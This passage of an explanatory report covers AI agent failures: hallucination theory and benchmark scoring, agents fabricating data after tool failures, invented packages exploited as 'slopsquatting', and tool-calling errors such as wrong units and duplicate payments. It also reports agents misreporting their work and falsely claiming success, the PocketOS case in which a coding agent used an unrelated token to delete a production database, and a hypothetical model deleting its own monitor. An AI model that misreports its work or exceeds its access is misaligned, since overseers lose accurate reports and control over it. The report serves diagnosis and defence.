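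A model that can't recognise errors in the quiz will also produce them. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects true statements, it gives each of them a probability of at most $1/|E|$. A calibrated model produces statements with such low probabilities about as often as they occur in the training text. The true ones can make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of its output, so the rest of the low-probability statements it produces must be errors.

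Birthdays are a good example because no pattern predicts them. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is $2/364$, or about 0.5%. A model that gets a tenth of the quiz wrong must give a false answer at least 19.5% of the time, minus $\delta$.

For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues also derive a bound from the training text alone. Facts that appear only once indicate how many never appear at all, much as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species can expect to find more. Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

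$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers per question. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The third term is about 0.5% for a billion examples but 90% for ten thousand, so the bound is useless for small collections. A supplier's account number is as arbitrary as a birthday and probably appears in no training text at all.

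These bounds apply to models that have completed only the first stage. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would imitate text very badly. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. No model will answer every question correctly, because some questions have no available answer, but a model can decline to answer.

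### Why scoring rewards a guess

Later training could teach models to decline to answer, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's repair to a program passes a set of tests. Under right-or-wrong marking, a model that is 60% sure of an answer averages 0.6 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, and guessing still scores better when the model is only 5% sure.

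They propose adding a confidence threshold $t$ to each question's instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess made with confidence $p$ then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For the model that is 60% sure, the results are:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Score for abstaining | Better choice |
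|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Guess |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | 0 | Abstain |

The paper itself prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.

A stated penalty helps only if the model can judge its own confidence and applies the threshold. *I-CALM* (2026) adds such payoffs to a model's prompt without retraining the model. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which studies open models under stated scoring rules, warns that a prompt's wording can also make a model abstain. A rise in "I don't know" answers is therefore weak evidence that the model is weighing the penalty.

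The theory also defines truth narrowly. According to *Innovation* (2026), the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala treats a statement as a fact only if the source of the training documents could have produced it. By that standard, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. An agent mostly works with facts from outside its training data, such as this week's invoices or an account balance, which it has to read from its context.

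The statistical bound therefore explains why a model makes up a birthday better than it explains why an agent falsely claims success. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened isn't missing a rare fact, because its own tool calls are in its context. The scoring argument fits this case better, because if the grader believes the report, claiming success scores higher than admitting a gap. A model that learned to overstate its work would be misaligned as well as wrong, and the same change in scoring might help with both problems.

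Kalai and colleagues published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026. They acknowledge that retrieval, self-checking and human feedback are effective remedies, but note that even the best models still hallucinate.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

Tools often fail without an error message. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model reports such failures. The researchers wrote 1,024 requests for a value that only a tool could supply, such as a bank balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. Their main analysis covers the 688 requests that matched the tool's description. When prompted to rely on the tool's value, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly in 14.10% of these cases, either presenting a value it didn't have or giving a false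 reason for withholding one.

| What the tool returned | Status label | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable information | OK | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | OK | 14.0% |
| An empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0% |
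| A timeout | Error | 0% |

The model reported the failure every time the tool labelled it as an error. When the tool labelled the result "OK", the model had to infer the failure from the data and often didn't. Some of these responses are less serious than the totals suggest, because the study also counts responses that repeat the garbled characters as the answer, and a balance of "#Zx!!" would mislead hardly anyone. Repeating outdated data is also a different failure from making something up.

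When the prompt required the model to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" on a line before its answer, the dishonest share fell to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the data, without giving it a way to declare failure, only reduced the share to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues also looked at nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none of their standard prompts includes instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

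Every tool call in the test failed, so the results can't show whether the extra line makes a model reject good data. The main model was also old by September 2026, although three others showed a similar pattern. For the invoice agent, a programmer could apply the finding without changing the prompt, by having the harness return an error whenever the account field in a supplier's record is empty.

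### Tools and packages that do not exist

Models also invent the tools themselves. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, asked for things that only a particular tool could supply, such as the current time in a named village. They gave the model either no tools or one irrelevant tool, and counted how often it made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one. They built the test from 296 tools and used it to study reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reasoning before it acts. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model:

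| Version of the model | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version, told not to use tools it doesn't have | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version, given further training in honesty | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

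The honesty training taught the model to prefer saying that a tool was missing, but it also removed almost half of the gain in ordinary tool use. Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase in invented tools to the reasoning step, because the two training runs were otherwise the same. However, the reasoning version also learned the ordinary tasks much better, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of more effective training. Stronger evidence comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which involved no tools but also made the model invent them more often.

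The effect is much smaller in newer models. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its rate without tools from 5.1% to 8.8%. All the models tested were small open ones, so the 90% figure can't be used to estimate the rate for the leading models of late 2026.

An outsider can exploit a hallucination when a model invents the name of a software package. Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, by name from public registries where anyone can upload. If models often suggest a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register its name and upload malicious code under it. This is called "slopsquatting", a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. A programmer might notice a strange name before installing the package, but an agent with a shell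 tool can suggest and install it within seconds.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) analyzes 199,840 responses to programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names in the responses did not exist at the time. In an earlier study of 2024 models, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The only open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, made up 4.8% of its package names, so the gap between the two groups has closed. The best commercial models have barely improved, since GPT-4 Turbo's rate was already 3.59% in the earlier study.

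All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package could affect users of several companies' models. Attackers don't seem to be exploiting this much yet. People registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months, and Churilov found one that was registered after the test for a package containing malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past.

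### Work that the agent did not do

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, for instance to check a payments program before its release. The tasks were feasible, and all the files fitted into each model's context. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent or one of its helpers. Agents still failed to cover every file in 67.9% of runs. A second model then compared each final report with the list of files covered:

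| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of these: claimed to be complete | Left the gap out | Admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| All twelve models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

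Skipping files can be sensible, since a good reviewer may search for the relevant parts. But agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file. Smyth and colleagues treat this overclaiming as separate from hallucination because the agent's tool record contradicts the claim. Under the broader definition used here, it is a hallucination about the agent's own work.

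Agents write similar reports in real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Tang and colleagues' lower figure for misreported work, 22.58%, is a share of programmers' complaints rather than of reports. In 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected from Reddit, agents misreported their own actions.

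In one of the sessions Yang and colleagues describe, a programmer's database was missing tables. The agent added code to create them and said that the tables would now exist in time. The programmer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. The agent had edited the program but had not confirmed that the edit worked. Of the claims that agents later admitted were wrong and that the researchers could classify, 69.3% overstated success in this way. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a disputed claim.

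Agents may report their results more accurately when the customer can check them. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which agents failed 1,730 times. In 616 of these failures, or 6% of all conversations, the agent told the customer that it had succeeded. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Telecom was the only setting that allowed this, so Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis. It is plausible because a customer whose phone still doesn't work will say so before the agent can close the case.

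### Remedies and their limits

Rewarding abstention works, but the right amount depends on the task. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a system that made three older GPT models abstain when they lacked evidence. Hallucinations fell to between 0% and 4%, but two of the models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. For an agent, abstaining usually means asking. With the whole €4,200 at stake and a question costing €5 of staff time, the earlier test for when to ask means that the agent should guess only if it is more than

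$$1 - \frac{5}{4200} \approx 99.9\%$$

sure. Kalai and colleagues concede that matching penalties to real harm is impractical in general benchmarks, so deployers have to set such thresholds themselves.

Grounding means having the model base its answer on a source it has just retrieved. This helps whenever the source contains the answer, for example when the firm's records list the supplier's account. Kalai and colleagues point out that if the search finds nothing, marking answers only as right or wrong still favours a guess. The model can also misread what it retrieves.

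Checking that an item exists is a weaker safeguard, because an invented name or number can match a real one. Raj and Sahu (2026) found in *Names Can Hurt* that half of the package names their detector flagged were already in the registry, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Similarly, the check digits in a European bank account number catch most randomly invented numbers, but not a valid number that belongs to a different supplier.

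The most direct remedy for invented actions is to compare the agent's claims with the harness's record. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the harness issue a signed receipt for every tool call, with facts such as names, prices and the number of results. Software can then detect when the agent claims a call that never happened, or reports five results when the tool returned three. The harness can also block a payment to an account number that does not appear earlier in the context.

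Receipts that prove what the agent did don't always show whether it achieved anything. In the database case, they would have confirmed the edit without revealing that the new code did nothing. Records can also have gaps. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) argues that ordinary logs don't reliably show whether the evidence supports a claim or whether the record is complete. For tests of agents, it recommends setting the list of runs beforehand, so that people can notice if one is missing.

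A second model can check claims that simple rules can't. Advani found that none of five AI judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could reliably tell false successes from real ones, because confident closing messages misled them. Their best score was below 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Newer models seem to do better. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the agent's earlier actions, and it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 80% when they only asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

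Checking a payment requires no such judgement, because the bank returns a status that ordinary code can read. The bookkeeping service could have the harness write the confirmation from that status, so the employee never has to rely on the model's account.

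## Tool-calling errors: when the aim is right and the action is wrong

An agent that has found the right invoice and account number can still pay the supplier €42 instead of €4,200, by writing 4200 in a field that counts cents. This is a tool-calling error, a mistake in choosing a tool, filling in its fields, ordering the calls or reading the results when the aim was right. The firm's approval rule doesn't catch this error. If the harness converts the figure correctly, the payment is €42, far below the €1,000 that requires a person's approval. If the harness also reads the figure as euros, it shows the employee a request to approve 4200, which looks right.

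A tool call can fail at six stages:

| Stage | Example in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | The agent calls `request_payment`, which bills the supplier |
| Filling in the arguments | It writes 4200 in a field that counts cents |
| Writing the format | It writes "5 December" where the tool requires 2026-12-05 |
| Ordering the calls | It pays first and looks up the supplier's record afterwards |
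| Reading the result | The lookup returns two suppliers with similar names, and it takes the first |
| Retrying | The payment call times out, and it pays again |

### What a format check can catch

Most tools come with a schema, a machine-readable list of their arguments with the type and permitted values of each. The harness can compare every call with the schema before running it. According to *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026), this comparison catches calls to tools that don't exist, missing or invented fields, and values of the wrong type, such as `amount="lots"`. It misses a call to the wrong tool if the arguments fit. If `pay` and `request_payment` both take a name, an amount and a currency, a call to `pay` passes even when the agent should have called `request_payment`.

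Checking the call against the schema doesn't catch the wrong unit, because 4200 is a valid number. The schema contains the tool's rules but not the invoice, so this check cannot show that the call doesn't match the invoice.

A format check can also reject a call whose meaning is clear. *TOUMAII* (2026), a collection of paired good and bad tool calls, includes two requests for the price of Bitcoin that differ only in "usd" and "USD". A case-sensitive tool would reject the second, which is a nuisance but does no damage.

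Errors of meaning now seem to be a larger problem than errors of format. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) found that choosing the wrong tool and making redundant calls were among the most common errors, while wrong types and invented values were consistently rarer. Malformed commands made up only 2.87% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected from programmers. But unfamiliar tools can still cause format errors. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), GPT-5 left out a required argument an average of 8.7 times per task at the second of four difficulty levels, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.3 even at the hardest level.

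### Errors that begin in the tool

The model can learn that a tool takes amounts in cents only from information in its context. If the tool's description reads "amount: the amount to pay", a careful programmer might well make the same mistake and write 4200.

Poor tool descriptions are common. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers, the programs that offer these tools. It found 3,449 cases where the description of an argument didn't match the schema or the code, and 3,093 with no description of what the tool returns. The software itself also has faults. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists tools that don't check their inputs and tools that fail without returning a proper error, so an agent may mistake the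 failure for a result.

Even an accurate interface can be awkward for a model. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) offered models the same actions through differently arranged tools. When the tools were merged, Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate was 69 percentage points higher if the software executed the action an invalid call stood for instead of rejecting the call. The model often chose the right action but couldn't express it in the required form. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a model uses a plausible tool name from its training instead of the one in the schema. It proposes changing the schema to suit the model.

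To decide where the fault lies, it helps to ask whether a competent programmer, given only the same tool description, would have written the right call. If not, the fault is mostly in the tool. If the description clearly specifies cents and the model enters the amount in euros, the fault is the model's, although whoever built the harness could still have made it check the amount against the purchase order.

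### A timeout and a second payment

The agent can also send a correct payment twice. Suppose the bank doesn't reply in time and the harness returns a timeout. The model treats this as a failure and repeats the call. But the bank may have already paid and only its reply was lost, or the first request may still be on its way. In either case, the supplier receives €8,400 in total.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes with tasks such as billing customers and publishing announcements. Nearly all the instructions told the agent to perform each action exactly once. The six leading models duplicated actions at very different rates, depending on what had gone wrong:

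| What happened to the request | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted on it, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The leading models handled lost replies well because they checked whether the action had happened before trying again. However, this check can't detect a first request that is still in transit.

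Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a known limit on the delay. Suppose an agent always completes the payment within time $T$ when the first request has vanished. It must then pay again by $T$. Now suppose the first request is merely slow and takes effect after a delay $\delta$, while the bank's records lag by $\lambda$. If

$$\delta > T + \lambda,$$

every check the agent makes before paying again gives the same answer as if the request had vanished. It therefore pays again in this case too, and the first payment goes through later.

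Waiting before checking works if the maximum delay is short and known. When requests took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of episodes right. When delays ranged up to two hours, waiting an hour improved accuracy, but only to 84%. Oddly, agents made fewer duplicates with services that offered no way to check (13%) than with those that did (about 30%). When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator.

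The better remedy, long used in payment software, is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent attaches to a request and reuses for every retry. The bank acts only on the first request with that key and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li added an optional key to every tool that needed one, agents used it in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

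For the two faults that checking could not resolve, the tool's design accounted for 81% of the explained variation in duplicates and the choice of model for only 8%. A double payment of this kind is therefore mainly the responsibility of whoever built the payment tool without keys. When the harness retried calls automatically, as ordinary software often does by default, the share of episodes with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The employee may also not learn of the second payment, because agents reported success in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

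The programmer also has to choose what goes into the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a time window. A retry in the next window would get a new key and could cause a second payment. Two genuine payments with the same details in one window would share a key and count as one. For invoices, the supplier's name and the invoice number would make a better key, as long as the bank stores it long enough to recognise a late retry.

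Some models make mistakes because of how a prompt describes a key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an invalid one. When the prompt introduced the invalid key as "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried safely with the valid key in only 10 of 40 cases, compared with 39 of 40 when the wording was "Alternative key string". Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, made no mistakes with either wording.

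### Tracing each argument to its origin

Instead of checking a call's format, a harness can check where its contents came from. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a guard that does this before a tool call runs. It ignores tools that only look things up and examines the rest at three levels:

1. Tool: does this tool help with the user's task? If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails.
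2. Parameter: can each argument be traced to the user's request or an earlier result? If the request mentions $30, an amount of $300 fails.
3. Interpretation: is this the only action that the context supports? If the user says "handle it" about a payment request, paying and declining are both possible, so the guard stops the call.

At the second level, let $a$ be the set of arguments, each a pair of a parameter $p$ and its value $v$, and let $E$ be the facts in the user's request and the earlier tool results. The guard requires that

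$$\forall (p,v) \in a \;\; \exists\, e \in E : \text{DerivedFrom}(p,v,e).$$

Each value needs a supporting fact, but it need not appear word for word. If the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, $1,700 passes. The guard exempts text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email. It also requires that the arguments as a whole suit the task. A language model makes most of these judgements by answering several narrow questions instead of one broad one. At the third level, the guard withholds the proposed call from the model so that the model doesn't simply justify it.

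She and colleagues compared the guard with a single direct question about whether the action was right. They averaged the results over eleven models:

| Measure | Logs tested | Direct question | Three-level guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 148 | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Wrong actions missed, WorkBench | 62 | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Correct runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench | 34 | 10.9% | 14.5% |
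| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench | 326 | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The 2.1% is mostly evidence about unclear requests, because She and colleagues chose those cases for their missing information. WorkBench is a better guide to wrong tools and arguments, and there the guard missed almost a fifth of the wrong actions. With GPT-5 as the judge, the guard missed more wrong actions than the direct question did (7.4% against 2.3%). But the direct question missed so few partly because it stopped 45% of the successful runs, which few offices would accept, while the guard stopped 13%.

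She and colleagues call all three kinds of failure "misalignment", but specify that they mean mistakes without malicious intent. In this report's terms, the first two are usually tool-calling errors, or hallucinations if the agent made up the value, and the third is an underspecified instruction. These figures, like Tang and colleagues' totals, are therefore weak evidence about any aims that training may have given the agents.

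The invoice case shows the limits of tracing. The number 4200 comes straight from the invoice, so the guard can flag it only if the tool's description mentions cents. When the agent repeats a payment after a timeout, the guard can again trace every argument to a source. It can also trace a fraudster's account number if the number comes from an email that the agent has read. The third level might still stop the payment to the fraudster, because the firm's records support paying a different account.

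### How small error rates add up

Even rare errors matter on long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ steps all succeed is $p^n$. At 99% per step,

$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

To get through 100 steps without an error 99% of the time, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.99% per step.

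The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at one task. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts succeeds eight times running with a probability of

$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%.$$

These figures assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which is seldom true of real agents. Suppose an agent always pays domestic invoices correctly and always gets foreign ones wrong, and one invoice in ten is foreign. It succeeds on 90% of attempts, and its pass^8 is also 90%, because it handles the same nine invoices in ten correctly every time. That agent is much easier to manage than one that fails at random, since the firm can give the foreign invoices to a person.

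Test results fall between these extremes. In Toloka's *TAU manufacturing*, a test of 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 60% of tasks in at least one of five runs but only 6% in all five. If all tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, the 60% would imply a success rate of about 17% per run, and the model would have solved only about 0.01% of tasks in all five runs. Differences between tasks account for much of the gap between 0.01% and 6%, but 6% is still far too low for a factory.

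Agents also correct themselves. In an example from *ReflectPO* (2026), an agent had to set a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. It entered 20000 in a tool that counted dollars, noticed the mistake and replaced the figure with 2857.14. If an agent makes an error at a share $e$ of steps and repairs a share $r$ of those errors in time, its chance of success becomes

$$\bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

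If $e$ is 1%, raising $r$ from zero to 80% increases the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 82%. But recovery depends on the action, since a budget limit is easy to overwrite and a payment may be impossible to recall. Mistakes can also make later ones more likely, which lowers the chance of success.

Research suggests that agents have been slow to become more consistent. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task, switching off deliberate randomness where the models allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and overall reliability improved much less than accuracy across those releases. Models generally coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request. In the customer-service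 tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Differences between runs also make models harder to compare. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran open models twice on the same 800 conversations, under conditions that turned out to make no difference. Depending on the model, 22 to 147 results switched between pass and fail.

### What the benchmarks measure

Those conversations come from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, one of the most cited tests of tool calling. In its multi-turn part, a scripted user makes requests to an agent that works with simulated services, such as a file system or a trading account. A program then checks whether the services end up in the right state and whether the agent has obtained the expected results. It doesn't penalise needless calls that leave the final state intact. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore calculated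 a second score, which fails any conversation with an unrequested destructive action, such as a deletion or a payment, or a repeated write:

| Model | Official score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9% | 59.1% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 36.1% |

A small open model specialised in tool calls beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the official score but loses to it on the stricter one. The unrequested actions cluster in conversations where the agent lacks the tool it needs and uses a destructive one instead.

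BFCL also penalises some questions that a good agent ought to ask. Its scripted user never answers, so an agent that asks for confirmation before a payment fails that turn. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that gpt-5.4 scored 34.0%, below open models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, even though it was the best of seven models at telling when it had enough information to act. Adding one line that told it not to ask raised its score by 13.5 to 23.5 points in three of the four categories, with no detectable improvement in that judgement. A developer who trained a model to do well on this test could end up with an agent that makes payments without confirming them first.

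The τ-bench family of tests is closer to office work. A language model plays a customer, and the agent must follow a company's written rules while it changes bookings or issues refunds. In 2024, gpt-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks. Faulty tasks caused some of the failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and *J-tau* (2026) reports that the revised version still contains unsolvable tasks. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since corrected more tasks and added tests with large document collections and voice calls.

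The newer *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) asks coding agents to build the customer-service agent themselves. The best set-up, which used Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of simulated conversations, while agents that human experts had designed passed 82.2%. The gap suggests that much depends on how well someone builds the tools and rules around a model. Scores are also low on Terminal-Bench 3.0, where agents work through a command line. GPT-5.6 Sol led at launch with 34.4%, though newer models have since overtaken it. These tasks are hard from start to finish, so an agent can fail without making a faulty tool call.

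### Tools that are harder to misuse

The easiest fix for the €42 payment is to make the amount field clearer. A programmer could rename it `amount_cents`, or require an amount and a currency together, as in "4200.00 EUR". A strict schema can also limit the currency to a short list. The best fix is for the harness to reject any payment that differs from the purchase order, because this would catch the error whatever its cause.

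Strictness can lower scores, as the 69-point gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B shows. But rejecting a call also lets the model correct it. In another setup in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points higher when the software rejected invalid calls and let the model retry than when the software guessed the intended call.

A retry is more likely to succeed if the error message explains the problem. A model can correct the amount after reading "`amount` is in cents: 4200 means €42.00, but the order is for €4,200.00", but "Invalid request" doesn't identify the mistake. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) includes uninformative messages among the faults it found in real projects. The message should also make clear whether retrying can help, because agents may otherwise endlessly repeat a call that cannot succeed, as *CRITICTOOL* (2025) warns.

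A trial run shows what a tool call would do without carrying it out. *Gecko* (2026) simulates tools for this purpose and uses a language model to check whether the arguments make sense, for example whether an interest rate lies between 0 and 1. The checking model is instructed to accept a value when in doubt, so it would probably let 4200 through. A preview from the bank's software, "€42.00 to Supplier", would be more useful if the employee or a program compares it with the invoice.

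MCP lets builders label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advice to the model. Kovalenko and Redchych added them to all 128 BFCL functions and found no measurable change in any of the eight models they tested. The labels are more useful in a harness, which can hold every call to a tool labeled destructive until a person approves it.

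## Finding out which source caused a failure

Suppose €4,200 leaves the firm's account and goes to a stranger instead of the supplier. The bank statement looks the same whatever went wrong inside the agent:

| Source | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Misalignment | The agent saw that the bank details had changed but paid anyway, because training had rewarded cleared invoices |
| Prompt injection | The email told the agent to skip the check on bank details |
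| Hallucination | The records contained no account number, so the agent made one up |
| Tool-calling error | The lookup returned two suppliers with similar names, and the agent took the first |

A failure can also have more than one source. For example, if training has given a model a strong tendency to clear invoices, the model may be more likely to follow an email that tells it to skip a check.

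The remedy for a failure depends on its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough, but a model deliberately evading oversight would get around the filter. The deletion alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding can also lead a model to delete important material, as the UK AISI points out.

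### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live database that held its customers' data. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The company's founder described the event a day later. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it went like this:

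1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login credentials didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
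4. It sent Railway a single request with the token, and Railway's software deleted the volume at once.

The volume held production data. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day reconstructing the rest from payment histories and emails.

Railway agrees on the main events but corrects some details. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps separate offsite backups and recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane confirms the recovery.

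The two sides also disagree about whether Railway tokens can be restricted. Crane wrote that they can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds, down to a single environment of a single project, but admits that Railway's set-up process made it easy to create a token with too much access. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens limit where a program can act, but the only option Abdelwahab mentions that PocketOS could have restricted to managing domains is a login system meant for third-party apps.

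Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee pointed out to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that the documentation warned of this. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

### Testing the explanations

Overreach fits the facts best, because nobody had asked for a deletion or given the agent that token for the task. The label describes what the agent did but doesn't explain why. Training is a plausible reason, since Opus 4.6 also overreached in Aikido's simulated gym and in a coding test. But neither test reproduced the situation at PocketOS, so the link to training is unproven.

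It is also unclear which instructions the agent broke. Crane says that Cursor's rules and the project's own rules both failed, but Crane's post quotes only one rule on destructive actions. That rule forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. A request to Railway is not a git command, so the agent arguably did not break the rule's wording, though it clearly violated the rule's purpose.

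A false assumption may explain why the damage was so large. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, it acted on a made-up fact about the volume, which counts as a hallucination. But the guess can't explain why it deleted anything, because nobody had asked it to delete staging data either.

There is little sign of a tool-calling error. The request was well formed and did what the documentation said it would. Neither account suggests that the agent meant a different volume and entered the wrong identifier, which would be a tool-calling error. Neither mentions any outside text that could have redirected the agent, so prompt injection also looks unlikely.

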